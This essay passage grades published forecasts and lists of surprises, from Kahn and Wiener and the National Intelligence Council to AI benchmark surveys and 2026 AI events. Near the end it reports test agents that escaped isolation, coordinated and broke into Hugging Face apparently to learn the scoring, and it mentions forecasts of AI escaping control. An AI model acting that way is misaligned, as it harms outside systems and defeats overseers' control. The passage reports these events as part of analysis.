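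Wording can also change ordinary forecasts of dates. Bouchard mentions a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years, mostly because one version asked about automating "tasks" and the other about "occupations". A LEAP report author replied that the two are not quite the same. The terms do differ, but that difference does not easily explain a 69-year gap.

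Bouchard objected most to a question in LEAP's first wave, saying it offered no scenario in which AI progress nearly stopped. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, and respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP's panellists would then choose each description as the best match. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots could load a dishwasher. Bouchard argued that calling this scenario "slow" could push people towards expecting more progress.

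The report's author replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the question was never meant to measure extremes. Some panellists had even said that the slow scenario had already happened. Adding more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. This is a reasonable defence for a question about the middle of the range, but anyone interested in surprises cannot use the answers to distinguish a world in which AI progress stops completely from one in which it continues slowly.

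The other dispute was about what the answers meant. The Institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid", as the blogger titotal (2025) explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The Institute planned to score answers by their squared error, so her best answer would be 36% rather than 23%.

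The two numbers are the same only if the whole panel is certain to recognise what happened. Bouchard gave the example of a volcano. If it erupts, practically all volcanologists will say that it has, so somebody who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%. The best answer under squared-error scoring would still be 51%, the average of 100% and 0% weighted by their probabilities. But few people would work this out during a survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

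The Institute asked how the panel would vote in 2030 because researchers can check the vote then and reward accurate forecasters, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that the method also helps to separate a stubborn panellist's own opinion from his view of what his colleagues will say. He pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error in one of the 18 questions did not undermine the rest.

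By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The sentence is now accurate, but it is still unclear which question each panellist thought they were answering. Titotal suggested asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then adding a separate question about how the panel will vote, which researchers can score. Organisers who want probabilities for rare events could also test whether the answer format changes the estimates, by asking half the panel for a percentage and the other half for a chance of 1 in some number, and publishing both results.

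## How published lists of surprises turned out

Organisers who collect possible surprises from a panel seldom check later how many happened. Four published lists, made by futurists, intelligence analysts, ecologists and a magazine, are clear enough to grade at least roughly. Their time horizons range from one to 33 years.

For each list, we can ask who made it and how, whether the compilers gave probabilities and a deadline, how precise the items were, how many of them happened, and which important events were missing. Many of the items are vague, so it helps to count hits twice, first crediting only events that happened as the compilers described them, then crediting anything of the same general kind.

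### Kahn and Wiener's innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, an American strategist known for his work on nuclear war, co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on five years of the institute's work. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. A shorter list of 25 "less likely but important possibilities" is closer to a list of surprises.

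Kahn and Wiener did not give individual items probabilities, but they described the 25 less likely items as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. On that reading, each of the 100 "very likely" items should have had a chance above 83%. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the optimistic estimates behind that list. Muehlhauser considers a weaker reading, in which they gave most items a 65 to 90% chance, but thinks the stronger one is more likely.

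"True" artificial intelligence was the first of the 25 less likely possibilities. By Kahn and Wiener's odds, it had at least a one-in-six chance of arriving by 2000, so for them it was a known unknown. The entry had no test for "true". Most people would say that it did not arrive, but some readers in 1967 might have accepted the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, as proof that it had. Practical fusion power and room-temperature superconductors were on the same list, and neither arrived. A few such failures do not show that the odds were wrong, because only about four of the 25 items would be expected to happen if each had the lowest probability in the range.

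Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded the other list. Eight experts from industry and universities rated each of the 100 innovations from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant "just wrong", and a 5 meant the experts wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

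This scale combines how impressive a prediction was with whether it came true, which can produce odd results. If four experts give an item 1 and the other four give it 3, the average is 2 and the item passes, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. If five give it 2 and three give it 3, the average is 2.4 and the item fails, although most of the panel thinks it has happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically inappropriate, but guesses that a better method would not change the main result.

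That result is poor for forecasters who expected at least 83 hits. Muehlhauser compares it with studies of untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who were right 70 to 80% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. The hit rate itself looks fairly ordinary compared with earlier forecasts. Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that fewer than half of Americans' technological predictions from that period had come true or were on the way. In his sample, field experts did no better than other people, and predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. It is hard to say how obvious each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 items was, because nobody asked other experts about them in 1967.

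The hits were also concentrated in computers and communication, where Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts were correct, against 50% or less in every other field. The best-rated items included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kay (1998) offers an explanation in *The future is not what it used to be*. Someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated the pace of change only in electronics.

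The list covered technical innovations, so it left out political and economic shocks such as the 1973 oil crisis and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

### The National Intelligence Council's potential Black Swans

The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) has a one-page table of eight "Potential Black Swans". The Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US government, discussed a draft of the report at meetings in almost 20 countries and ran a public blog with more than 140 posts. Reviewers it had commissioned to assess the four earlier editions found that it tended to underestimate the speed of change, and they asked for more attention to crises. The Council wrote that predicting the future would be "an impossible feat", and the table has no probabilities and no deadline other than the year in the report's title.

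The deadline is still four years away, but most items had a fairly clear status by October 2026.

| Potential Black Swan | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | Happened (COVID-19) | Happened |
| Much more rapid climate change | Cannot tell, because the item has no threshold | Happened (record heat in 2023 and 2024) |
| Collapse of the euro or the EU | No | Partly (the UK left the EU) |
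| A democratic or collapsed China | No | No |
| A reformed Iran | No | Partly (the nuclear agreement of 2015) |
| Nuclear war, or an attack with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons | No, if the attack has to disrupt the whole world | Happened (sarin in Syria in 2013, the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017) |
| Solar storm that knocks out satellites or power grids | No | No |
| Collapse or sudden retreat of US power | No | Partly (cuts to foreign aid and withdrawals from international bodies in 2025) |

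A strict judge would count one of the eight items as a hit, and a generous judge could count six. Other judges might reasonably score an item or two differently, but the gap would remain large. The gap comes mostly from items that join several events with "or", or that describe a change without saying how big it must be. The item on China covers two opposite outcomes, which call for very different preparations.

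The pandemic item was much better. The Council described an easily transmissible new respiratory pathogen that kills or incapacitates more than 1% of its victims and causes suffering and death worldwide within six months. The first known cases of COVID-19 date from December 2019, and by the end of June 2020 there were about ten million confirmed cases and half a million confirmed deaths. The Council had said that nobody could predict the pathogen, the time or the place, so it described only the kind of event. A health minister who took the item seriously could still have stocked masks and ventilators.

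But the pandemic was also one of the least surprising items, because public health specialists had been preparing for one for decades. The solar storm was hardly a Black Swan either. The Council wrote that crippling storms recur less than a century apart. If they occur at a constant rate, the chance of one or more in the 18 years to 2030 is at least about one in six. This is the only item in the table whose probability a reader can roughly estimate.

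Defense Media Network's *What are Black Swans?*, written soon after the report, shows how current news can distort such judgments. It called the collapse of the euro or the EU more plausible than before and a sudden American retreat "not that far-fetched", but made no such comment about the pandemic. Greece kept the euro, and the number of countries using it grew from 17 to 21.

The table includes neither Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine nor the rise of generative AI. The main text did better on Russia, since the National Intelligence Council wrote that a Russia that failed to modernise could become a growing regional and global threat. If someone chose COVID-19, the invasion, generative AI and Brexit as the period's four main shocks, the table would cover one of the four, or two if Brexit counts as a partial collapse of the EU. The Council dropped the year from the title of the next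 edition of *Global Trends* because it thought the year conveyed "a false precision". This may be more honest, but the year was the only deadline for the forecasts.

### The first global scan of conservation issues

In 2009 the Cambridge conservation biologist William Sutherland and 22 colleagues chose 15 emerging issues that might affect wildlife. They published them as *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010). Horizon scanning is a systematic search for threats and opportunities that people in a field do not yet recognise well. The group repeated the exercise every year, and *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes its 15 issues as insufficiently known "by the conservation community". These issues are therefore imaginable surprises in Schneider's sense, though the group gave no probabilities for them.

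In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used the scientific literature and the news to check what had become of the original 15 issues a decade later. Five issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment, appeared to have had widespread effects and attention. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The hit rate was 33% counting only the first five issues, or 73% including the six with moderate effects.

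This is a good result for a list of poorly known issues, but there are reasons to discount it. Eight of the nine reviewers had helped make the original list. They also measured both attention and effects, and the scan itself may have attracted some of the attention. Synthetic meat is a doubtful success. No company had sold meat grown from cells when the review appeared, so synthetic meat must have mainly influenced research, investment and discussion by then.

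Sutherland and colleagues wrote cautiously that five issues "appeared" to have had widespread salience and effects. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* puts the result more strongly, stating that the same five "have become major global issues".

A fairer test would compare the 15 issues with those that the scanners considered in 2009 and rejected. If the rejected issues had become important just as often, the scanners would have shown that they could collect promising topics but not that they could choose among them. The review also started from the list, so it could not measure what share of important issues the list had missed. One likely omission is gene editing with CRISPR, which some conservationists hope to use against invasive species. Researchers first showed how to cut chosen stretches of DNA with CRISPR in 2012, so the scanners could at best have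 listed gene editing in general.

In The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), the organisers recommend balancing novelty against a realistic chance that the issue will become significant. In their experience, the most successful issues were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, rather than general questions that many people had already heard of. Adding detail makes a description less probable, but lionfish were already breeding off the American coast in 2009, so the scanners could identify the issue by noticing a small change and judging that it would grow. The exercise had a budget of only £9,000 a year.

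### Politico's scenarios for 2024 and 2025

In the introduction to its 2025 list, reproduced in The Glittering Eye's *Non-Predictions*, Politico claimed that "a number of predictions" from the previous year's exercise had proved "eerily prescient", but did not say how many had failed. It also avoided saying whether the new scenarios would happen, which gave it an excuse if they didn't.

The 2025 list had 15 items, each by a different contributor. The organisers did not ask for probabilities, and the deadline was the end of the year. Judging by the headings, none of the items clearly happened. Israelis and Palestinians did not agree on two states, Aleksandr Lukashenko stayed in power in Belarus and nobody revealed a secret South Korean nuclear weapons programme. One contributor imagined a secret deal to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but in June Israel and the United States bombed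 Iran's nuclear sites. A generous judge might accept about five items. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, which fell well short of an alliance. A large power cut occurred, but in Spain and Portugal instead of the United States. A third item, a change in the world's alliances, happens in some form every year. The other two are by Amy Webb and Gary Marcus.

Webb wrote that after the US election hostile groups would turn to the financial markets. As heise online summarises her scenario, they could use AI to write believable rumours and find the best time to release them, and so make the markets falter. US shares fell by more than 10% in two days in April 2025, but the cause was Trump's announcement of new tariffs. A few days later the total value of US shares briefly rose by trillions of dollars because of a false report that he might pause the tariffs. As in Webb's scenario,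 a rumour moved the market, but it moved the market up, and there is no sign that AI or a hostile group was behind it. US shares ended the year about 16% higher.

### Marcus's cyberattack

In Politico, Marcus described his event as the worst cyberattack in history, perhaps carried out with help from generative AI. In *Review of past predictions*, he wrote that "we may well see" a large-scale attack in which generative AI "plays an important causal role", under the heading "Low confidence, but worth discussing". This second version requires AI to be involved but doesn't require the attack to be the worst in history, so either version could come true without the other.

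The worst cyberattack in history by cost did not happen in 2025. The most expensive single attack that year was probably the one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which closed factories for more than a month. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, reports an estimated cost of about $2.5 billion, compared with the White House's estimate of about $10 billion for the NotPetya attack of 2017. According to Computer Weekly, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, placed the Jaguar attack in Category 3 on its five-point "hurricane" scale.

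Someone determined to defend the item could still point to a record. Infosecurity Europe's *Top 5 Cyber-Attacks of 2025* describes the theft of about $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit as the largest crypto heist ever. Depending on how "largest" is defined, an attack could set a record by money stolen, total cost, number of victims or length of disruption.

The other version more plausibly came true. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic called this a large-scale cyberattack. AI clearly played an important part, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, so a strict judge might not accept "large-scale". The more dramatic AI attacks of 2026 came too late to count.

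Critics thought the idea unremarkable from the start. One reader of Marcus's blog called it "a rock-solid prediction even without Gen AI", because hacks of US medical records had increased every year. If serious cyberattacks have occurred for 25 years without getting better or worse, the worst one so far is equally likely to have come in any of those years, so the chance that it came in the latest is 1/25, or 4%. If attacks are getting worse, the chance is higher. Marcus's "small but very real possibility" is therefore about what someone would expect without knowing anything about generative AI. The part about AI was more informative and came closer to happening.

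The blogger SocraticGadfly (2025), in *Politico's futurists?*, reviewed all 15 items and argued that only the South Korean weapons programme could be a Black Swan. He considered an AI cyberattack almost obvious, a recession due and a pandemic always possible, and he found most of the others too implausible to take seriously. Taleb's definition supports him on the familiar dangers but not on the implausible events, because an event that informed people consider impossible is a good candidate for a Black Swan. Even the Korean programme would be a Black Swan only to outsiders.

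### Comparing the hit rates

The four lists look very different side by side.

| List | Years covered | Strict hit rate | Generous hit rate | Strict rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | 45% | not measured | 1.8% |
| National Intelligence Council | 14 so far | 13% | 75% | 0.9% |
| Conservation scan | 10 | 33% | 73% | 4.0% |
| Politico for 2025 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

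The last column shows the yearly chance each item would need to produce the strict hit rate over the whole period. For the conservation scan, a 4% yearly chance gives each item a 0.96¹⁰, or about 67%, chance of not having happened after ten years, which matches the ten issues out of 15 that did not become widespread. These figures are rough, because inventions and pandemics do not arrive in the same way. Even so, Politico's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each of its items had the same 4% chance as the conservation issues, there would still be no hits in 54% of years.

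The table is also no evidence that intelligence analysts are worse at this than ecologists. Sutherland's group looked for changes that had already begun, while the Council listed upheavals such as nuclear war, so its list should have a low hit rate. Kahn and Wiener chose their 100 items because they thought them likely, so a 45% hit rate was a failure by their own standard.

### Lists that disclaim prediction

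Some people who compile these lists say hit rates don't matter. Byron Wien, an investment strategist at Morgan Stanley and later at Blackstone, published ten surprises every January from 1986 until his death in 2023. He wanted to stretch investors' thinking, but his definition of a surprise was quite testable. It was an event that the average investor would give about a one-in-three chance but that Wien thought more likely than not.

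In a typical year, at least five of Wien's ten surprises should happen if he was right about them, and three or four if the average investor was right. One year isn't enough to tell who was right. If the items are independent, the chance of five or more hits is 62% when each has a 50% probability and 21% when each has a one-in-three probability. After ten years, the difference between about 50 hits and about 33 would be fairly convincing. A critic would also have to check that investors gave each event a one-in-three chance, since Wien chose that figure himself.

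The Danish bank Saxo makes a weaker claim for its yearly Outrageous Predictions. Saxo's *Executive Summary* for 2026 describes them as "low-probability, high-impact thought experiments", not as a forecast. The eight scenarios include a Fortune 500 company appointing an AI model as its chief executive, badly supervised AI agents causing damage that costs a trillion dollars to repair, and a quantum computer breaking the encryption banks use. Saxo says it wants to "widen the aperture" and welcomes argument about the scenarios.

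By that standard almost any result is a success, even an argument about whether the list is silly. Saxo also labels the page as marketing material, which succeeds if enough people read it. But not all the scenarios were as outrageous as the title suggests. One was that SpaceX would sell shares to the public at a valuation above a trillion dollars, and within weeks news organisations reported that the company was planning such a sale. Another is that the US midterm elections of November 2026 will go smoothly.

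*From Humanoid Soldiers to an IRGC Coup* (2025), by the consultancy Wikistrat, also describes its five wild cards for 2026 as "stress tests", not predictions. They include a coup by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and a revolt against automation in America's old industrial states. A bank passes a stress test if it would still have enough capital after an imagined recession. To use Wikistrat's scenarios as stress tests, a reader would need a plan to test and a similar standard for passing, such as a rule that a factory must be able to keep running for a month without its main supplier.

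To measure whether such lists help, researchers could give half of a group of risk managers a list of wild cards and have the other half spend the same time discussing their plans as usual. Judges who did not know which half had seen the list would then count the real weaknesses each half found. Gallop and Bischoff tested premortems in much the same way. A list could do well in this test even if none of its events happened.

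### Hindsight, memory and the choice of events

Forecasts are harder to grade when the judge already knows what happened. Business Insider's *6 disastrous 'black swan' events that could happen by 2030* found "an uncanny similarity" between Brexit and the National Intelligence Council's item on the collapse of the euro or the EU. But the Council had described a disorderly Greek exit from the euro that would do eight times as much damage as the Lehman Brothers bankruptcy. The UK never used the euro. A bank that had prepared for a Greek exit would have worried about deposits in Athens, which would have done little to prepare it for new customs checks at Dover.

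Strict grading can lead to the opposite mistake, counting a useful item as a miss. heise online's example of a Black Swan is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update stopped computers at airports, businesses and hospitals. An item about a huge cyberattack would have counted as a miss, because there was no attacker. Yet a hospital that had prepared for such an attack by practising with paper records would have coped better with the failure. It is therefore fairer here to ask what a reader would have prepared for than to require a strict match between the two events.

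One way to detect hindsight is to have judges compare a list with the main events of both the right year and a wrong one, without telling them which year the list was for. Suppose it was for 2025. If the judges find four matches for 2025 and three for 2023, most of the matches probably come from loose wording. If they find four for 2025 and none for 2023, the compilers deserve more credit.

People also remember hits better than misses. Even if each of Politico's 15 items had only a 10% chance, at least one would happen in 79% of years, so the magazine could usually find a success to mention. Dozens of lists appear every January, and almost any event that follows will be on at least one of them. The same problem affects people who grade themselves, even when they are fairly candid. Marcus judged all seven of his core predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", with one possible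 exception, and suggested partial credit for calling it the year of AI disillusionment. He also wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who gave OpenAI far more money than he expected. But one of the seven predictions was that AI companies would have very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors, and reasonable people could disagree about what counts as very little.

More precise items make self-grading less of a problem. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine forecasts, which the compilers promise to grade the following year. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents, and any reader can check whether that rule exists.

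Taleb's point that a warning people act on can later look like a false alarm also applies to finance. A commenter on Econbrowser pointed out that Italy's banks did not collapse while everyone was worrying about them, whereas the Asian financial crisis began in Thailand, a small economy. But to excuse a miss this way, compilers would need to show that someone acted on the warning and that the action made a difference.

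How much a list covers can depend on who chooses the important events. Wikistrat's three biggest shocks of 2025 were the public quarrel between Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar, and India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan. None of these appears among the headings of Politico's list. A banker would probably have chosen the April tariffs instead. Wikistrat also says that people had dismissed these shocks as impossible. That is doubtful for the treaty, because India had formally told Pakistan in 2023 and 2024 that it wanted to change the terms.

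A judge could combine the year-end reviews of several newspapers and keep the events that most of them include, but this works only for events whose importance is obvious at once. In October 1969, researchers in California sent the first message over the ARPANET, which grew into the internet. Any newspaper's review of that year would have led with the moon landing, and a forecaster who listed the ARPANET instead would have received no credit for decades.

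## AI surprises of 2025 and 2026 compared with earlier forecasts

Forecasters in AI surveys and tournaments usually give probabilities that events will happen by a set date, so their forecasts are a better record than most published lists for checking the events of 2025 and 2026. They also help show which of the four relations each event has to the earlier record, ranging from named but thought unlikely to absent from it.

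### Test scores and the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters have underestimated progress on some AI tests since at least 2021. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of how AI systems would score on four standard tests, called benchmarks. The table shows the forecasts for the end of June 2022 and the best results by then.

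| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school pupils) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach about 50% in 2025, but it did so in one year. They slightly overestimated progress on altered images, so they did not underestimate AI in every area.

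In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the superforecasters had put the chance of this by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

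The tournament had included the event, and its participants had thought it unlikely. The possibility was already well known in the field, since researchers had declared an AI gold medal a public goal in 2019. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

The superforecasters also gave low chances to three other AI results in the tournament. They gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, while the experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If these results and the Olympiad medal had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But they were not independent, because better language models helped with all four. If one advance had produced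 them all, the superforecasters' chance could have been as high as 2.3%, their figure for the least likely of the four.

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend.

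Experts in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey on AI, soon made an error like the one on MATH. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030, though later systems could score lower on newer sets of problems because the site changes them over time.

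### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report expert forecasts of the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score at the time of the survey was 19%. The median expert expected it to reach 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Some panellists thought training data would run short, and one mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

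The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. It reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, in which 421 participants made forecasts around the start of the year. Their median forecast was 40%. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%. LEAP's experts answered months later than the AI Digest's participants but were further from the result, possibly because LEAP showed them the 19% that Epoch AI had measured, although OpenAI had already claimed 24% for its o3 model in December 2024.

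In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems that Epoch AI added after Tiers 1 to 3. The score is far above the 75% that LEAP's median expert expected for 2030, but LEAP asked only about Tiers 1 to 3, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as running from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student.

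A system that solves nearly all the hardest problems can probably solve more than three-quarters of the easier ones, so the LEAP forecast for 2030 has very likely come true four years early. This is an inference, and OpenAI's figure also calls for some caution because the company paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of its problems. The experts had not ruled out such progress, as the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 70% by the end of 2027 and above 93% by the end of 2030.

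A prediction market forecast did use the right tier. In May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* showed a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. The market divided the range from 0% to 100% into eight bands, so one of them had to contain the result. Forecasters can therefore badly misjudge the probabilities on a question about a score, but the answer is always one they could have listed in advance.

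The number of errors in the benchmark itself was also a surprise. Epoch AI had considered the problem but badly underestimated its size. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, published in June 2026, says the final correction addressed errors in 42%.

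These errors could determine how LEAP's forecast resolves. Murphy and colleagues wrote that if anyone changed the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the institute would have AI systems tested on the original set from April 2025. This rule was meant to keep the question fair, but nobody seems to have considered that the original set might be the worse version. Epoch AI has since corrected 123 of those 300 problems and removed five. If all 128 had wrong official answers, a system that solved every problem correctly would score 172/300, or 57%, and the forecast of 75% would look too high. The true ceiling is probably higher, because some of the faults may not have affected the answer. If testing on the original set proves impossible, the institute can ask outside experts to settle the question.

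### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The AI Digest's participants were mostly early in their careers and expected very rapid progress, but their errors went in both directions. They forecast 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the result was 82%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the result was 80.9%. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high, and it did. They gave a 40% chance of the same rise for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

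Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, published a review of her answers. She had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion in December 2025, when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

Part of her revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion. A friend of hers put the true figure at the end of 2024 nearer $6.4 billion. Her forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.8, which would have given about $24 billion from the higher start, so the low starting figure explains roughly half of her error. Revenue also grew faster than she expected.

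Cotra then made a new set of forecasts for the end of 2026. The table compares three of her medians with the latest figures.

| Quantity | Median for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task that an AI system completes half the time, in hours of human work | 24 | At least 16 (May) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 169 | 167 (September) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | Perhaps $135 billion without xAI |

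METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete. In its May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it called results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra had given a 20% chance that the true figure would be too long for METR to measure accurately. The index score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. By Cotra's calculation, a score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, which is further indirect evidence that systems have passed LEAP's 75%. The revenue figure is the sum of almost $70 billion for OpenAI, reported by Axios in September, and more than $65 billion for Anthropic, reported by Reuters in August. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the total is only a rough guide.

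Her forecasts of what AI will be able to do are harder to check. She was about 80% sure that by the end of the year an AI system could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and equally sure that it could not organise a typical wedding for 100. Where a direct test is impractical, she plans to rely on friends who understand AI. She expects to be right about four of the five tasks on each list.

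Cotra's list also includes four more extreme possibilities for 2026:

- AI research that would slow by less than 25% if the leading company dismissed all its technical staff (10%)
- an AI system better than the world's top expert in every field (5%)
- AI systems that could survive and multiply without people (2.5%)
- AI systems that escape human control so completely that even the US military could not stop them (0.5%)

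None of these had clearly happened by early October. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, which is far from the first possibility. If none happens by the end of the year, that will be little evidence of how good her forecasts were, because she thought each was unlikely. The percentages are still much more useful to readers than a list that presents all four simply as things that might happen.

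### The US directive of 12 June 2026

The directive of 12 June was an export-control order that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP had asked experts about a similar event, a government restriction on a model's first release, but the order fell outside that question because both models were already available. The median expert had given a first-release restriction by the US, the UK or the EU a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

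Both groups of panellists gave reasons that were partly right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model. They thought the EU might act first, under powers that would take effect in August 2026. They were right to expect government action soon but wrong about which government would act. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. The directive fits that argument quite well, since it limited who could use models that were already available.

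Earlier texts had also described this kind of event. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Anyone who followed export policy therefore knew that the US government might treat an AI model as a controlled export, although suspending foreigners' access to a model they were already using went further than the rule.

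Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a broader prediction in April 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He wrote that if AI mastered cyberwarfare, there would be "intense pressure for government to step in", and AI companies would end up in the same category as uranium miners. The comparison was a good one, since governments restrict uranium exports. But he expected the pressure to fall mainly on models that anyone can download, and both of Anthropic's models were closed.

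A company has to prepare differently for a blocked release than for suspended access. Suppose a German software firm had taken LEAP's question seriously. If the US blocked the release of a new model, the firm would keep using the old one and lose only an improvement. If the US suspended access to a model the firm already used, its product might stop working that day. To prepare for a suspension, the firm would need a second supplier and software that could switch between the two. LEAP's 50% figure would not have given the firm a reason to do this, even though the question was about almost the same event.

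### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, and published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. METR investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

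Much of this had appeared in earlier forecasts. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional company whose safety team finds in early 2027 that its latest system might be able to break into other computers, copy itself there and avoid detection if it wanted to survive on its own. The real agents attempted less, and did so about half a year earlier than in the scenario. Alexander also predicted in his essay that "AI will scare people with hacking before it scares people with bioterrorism".

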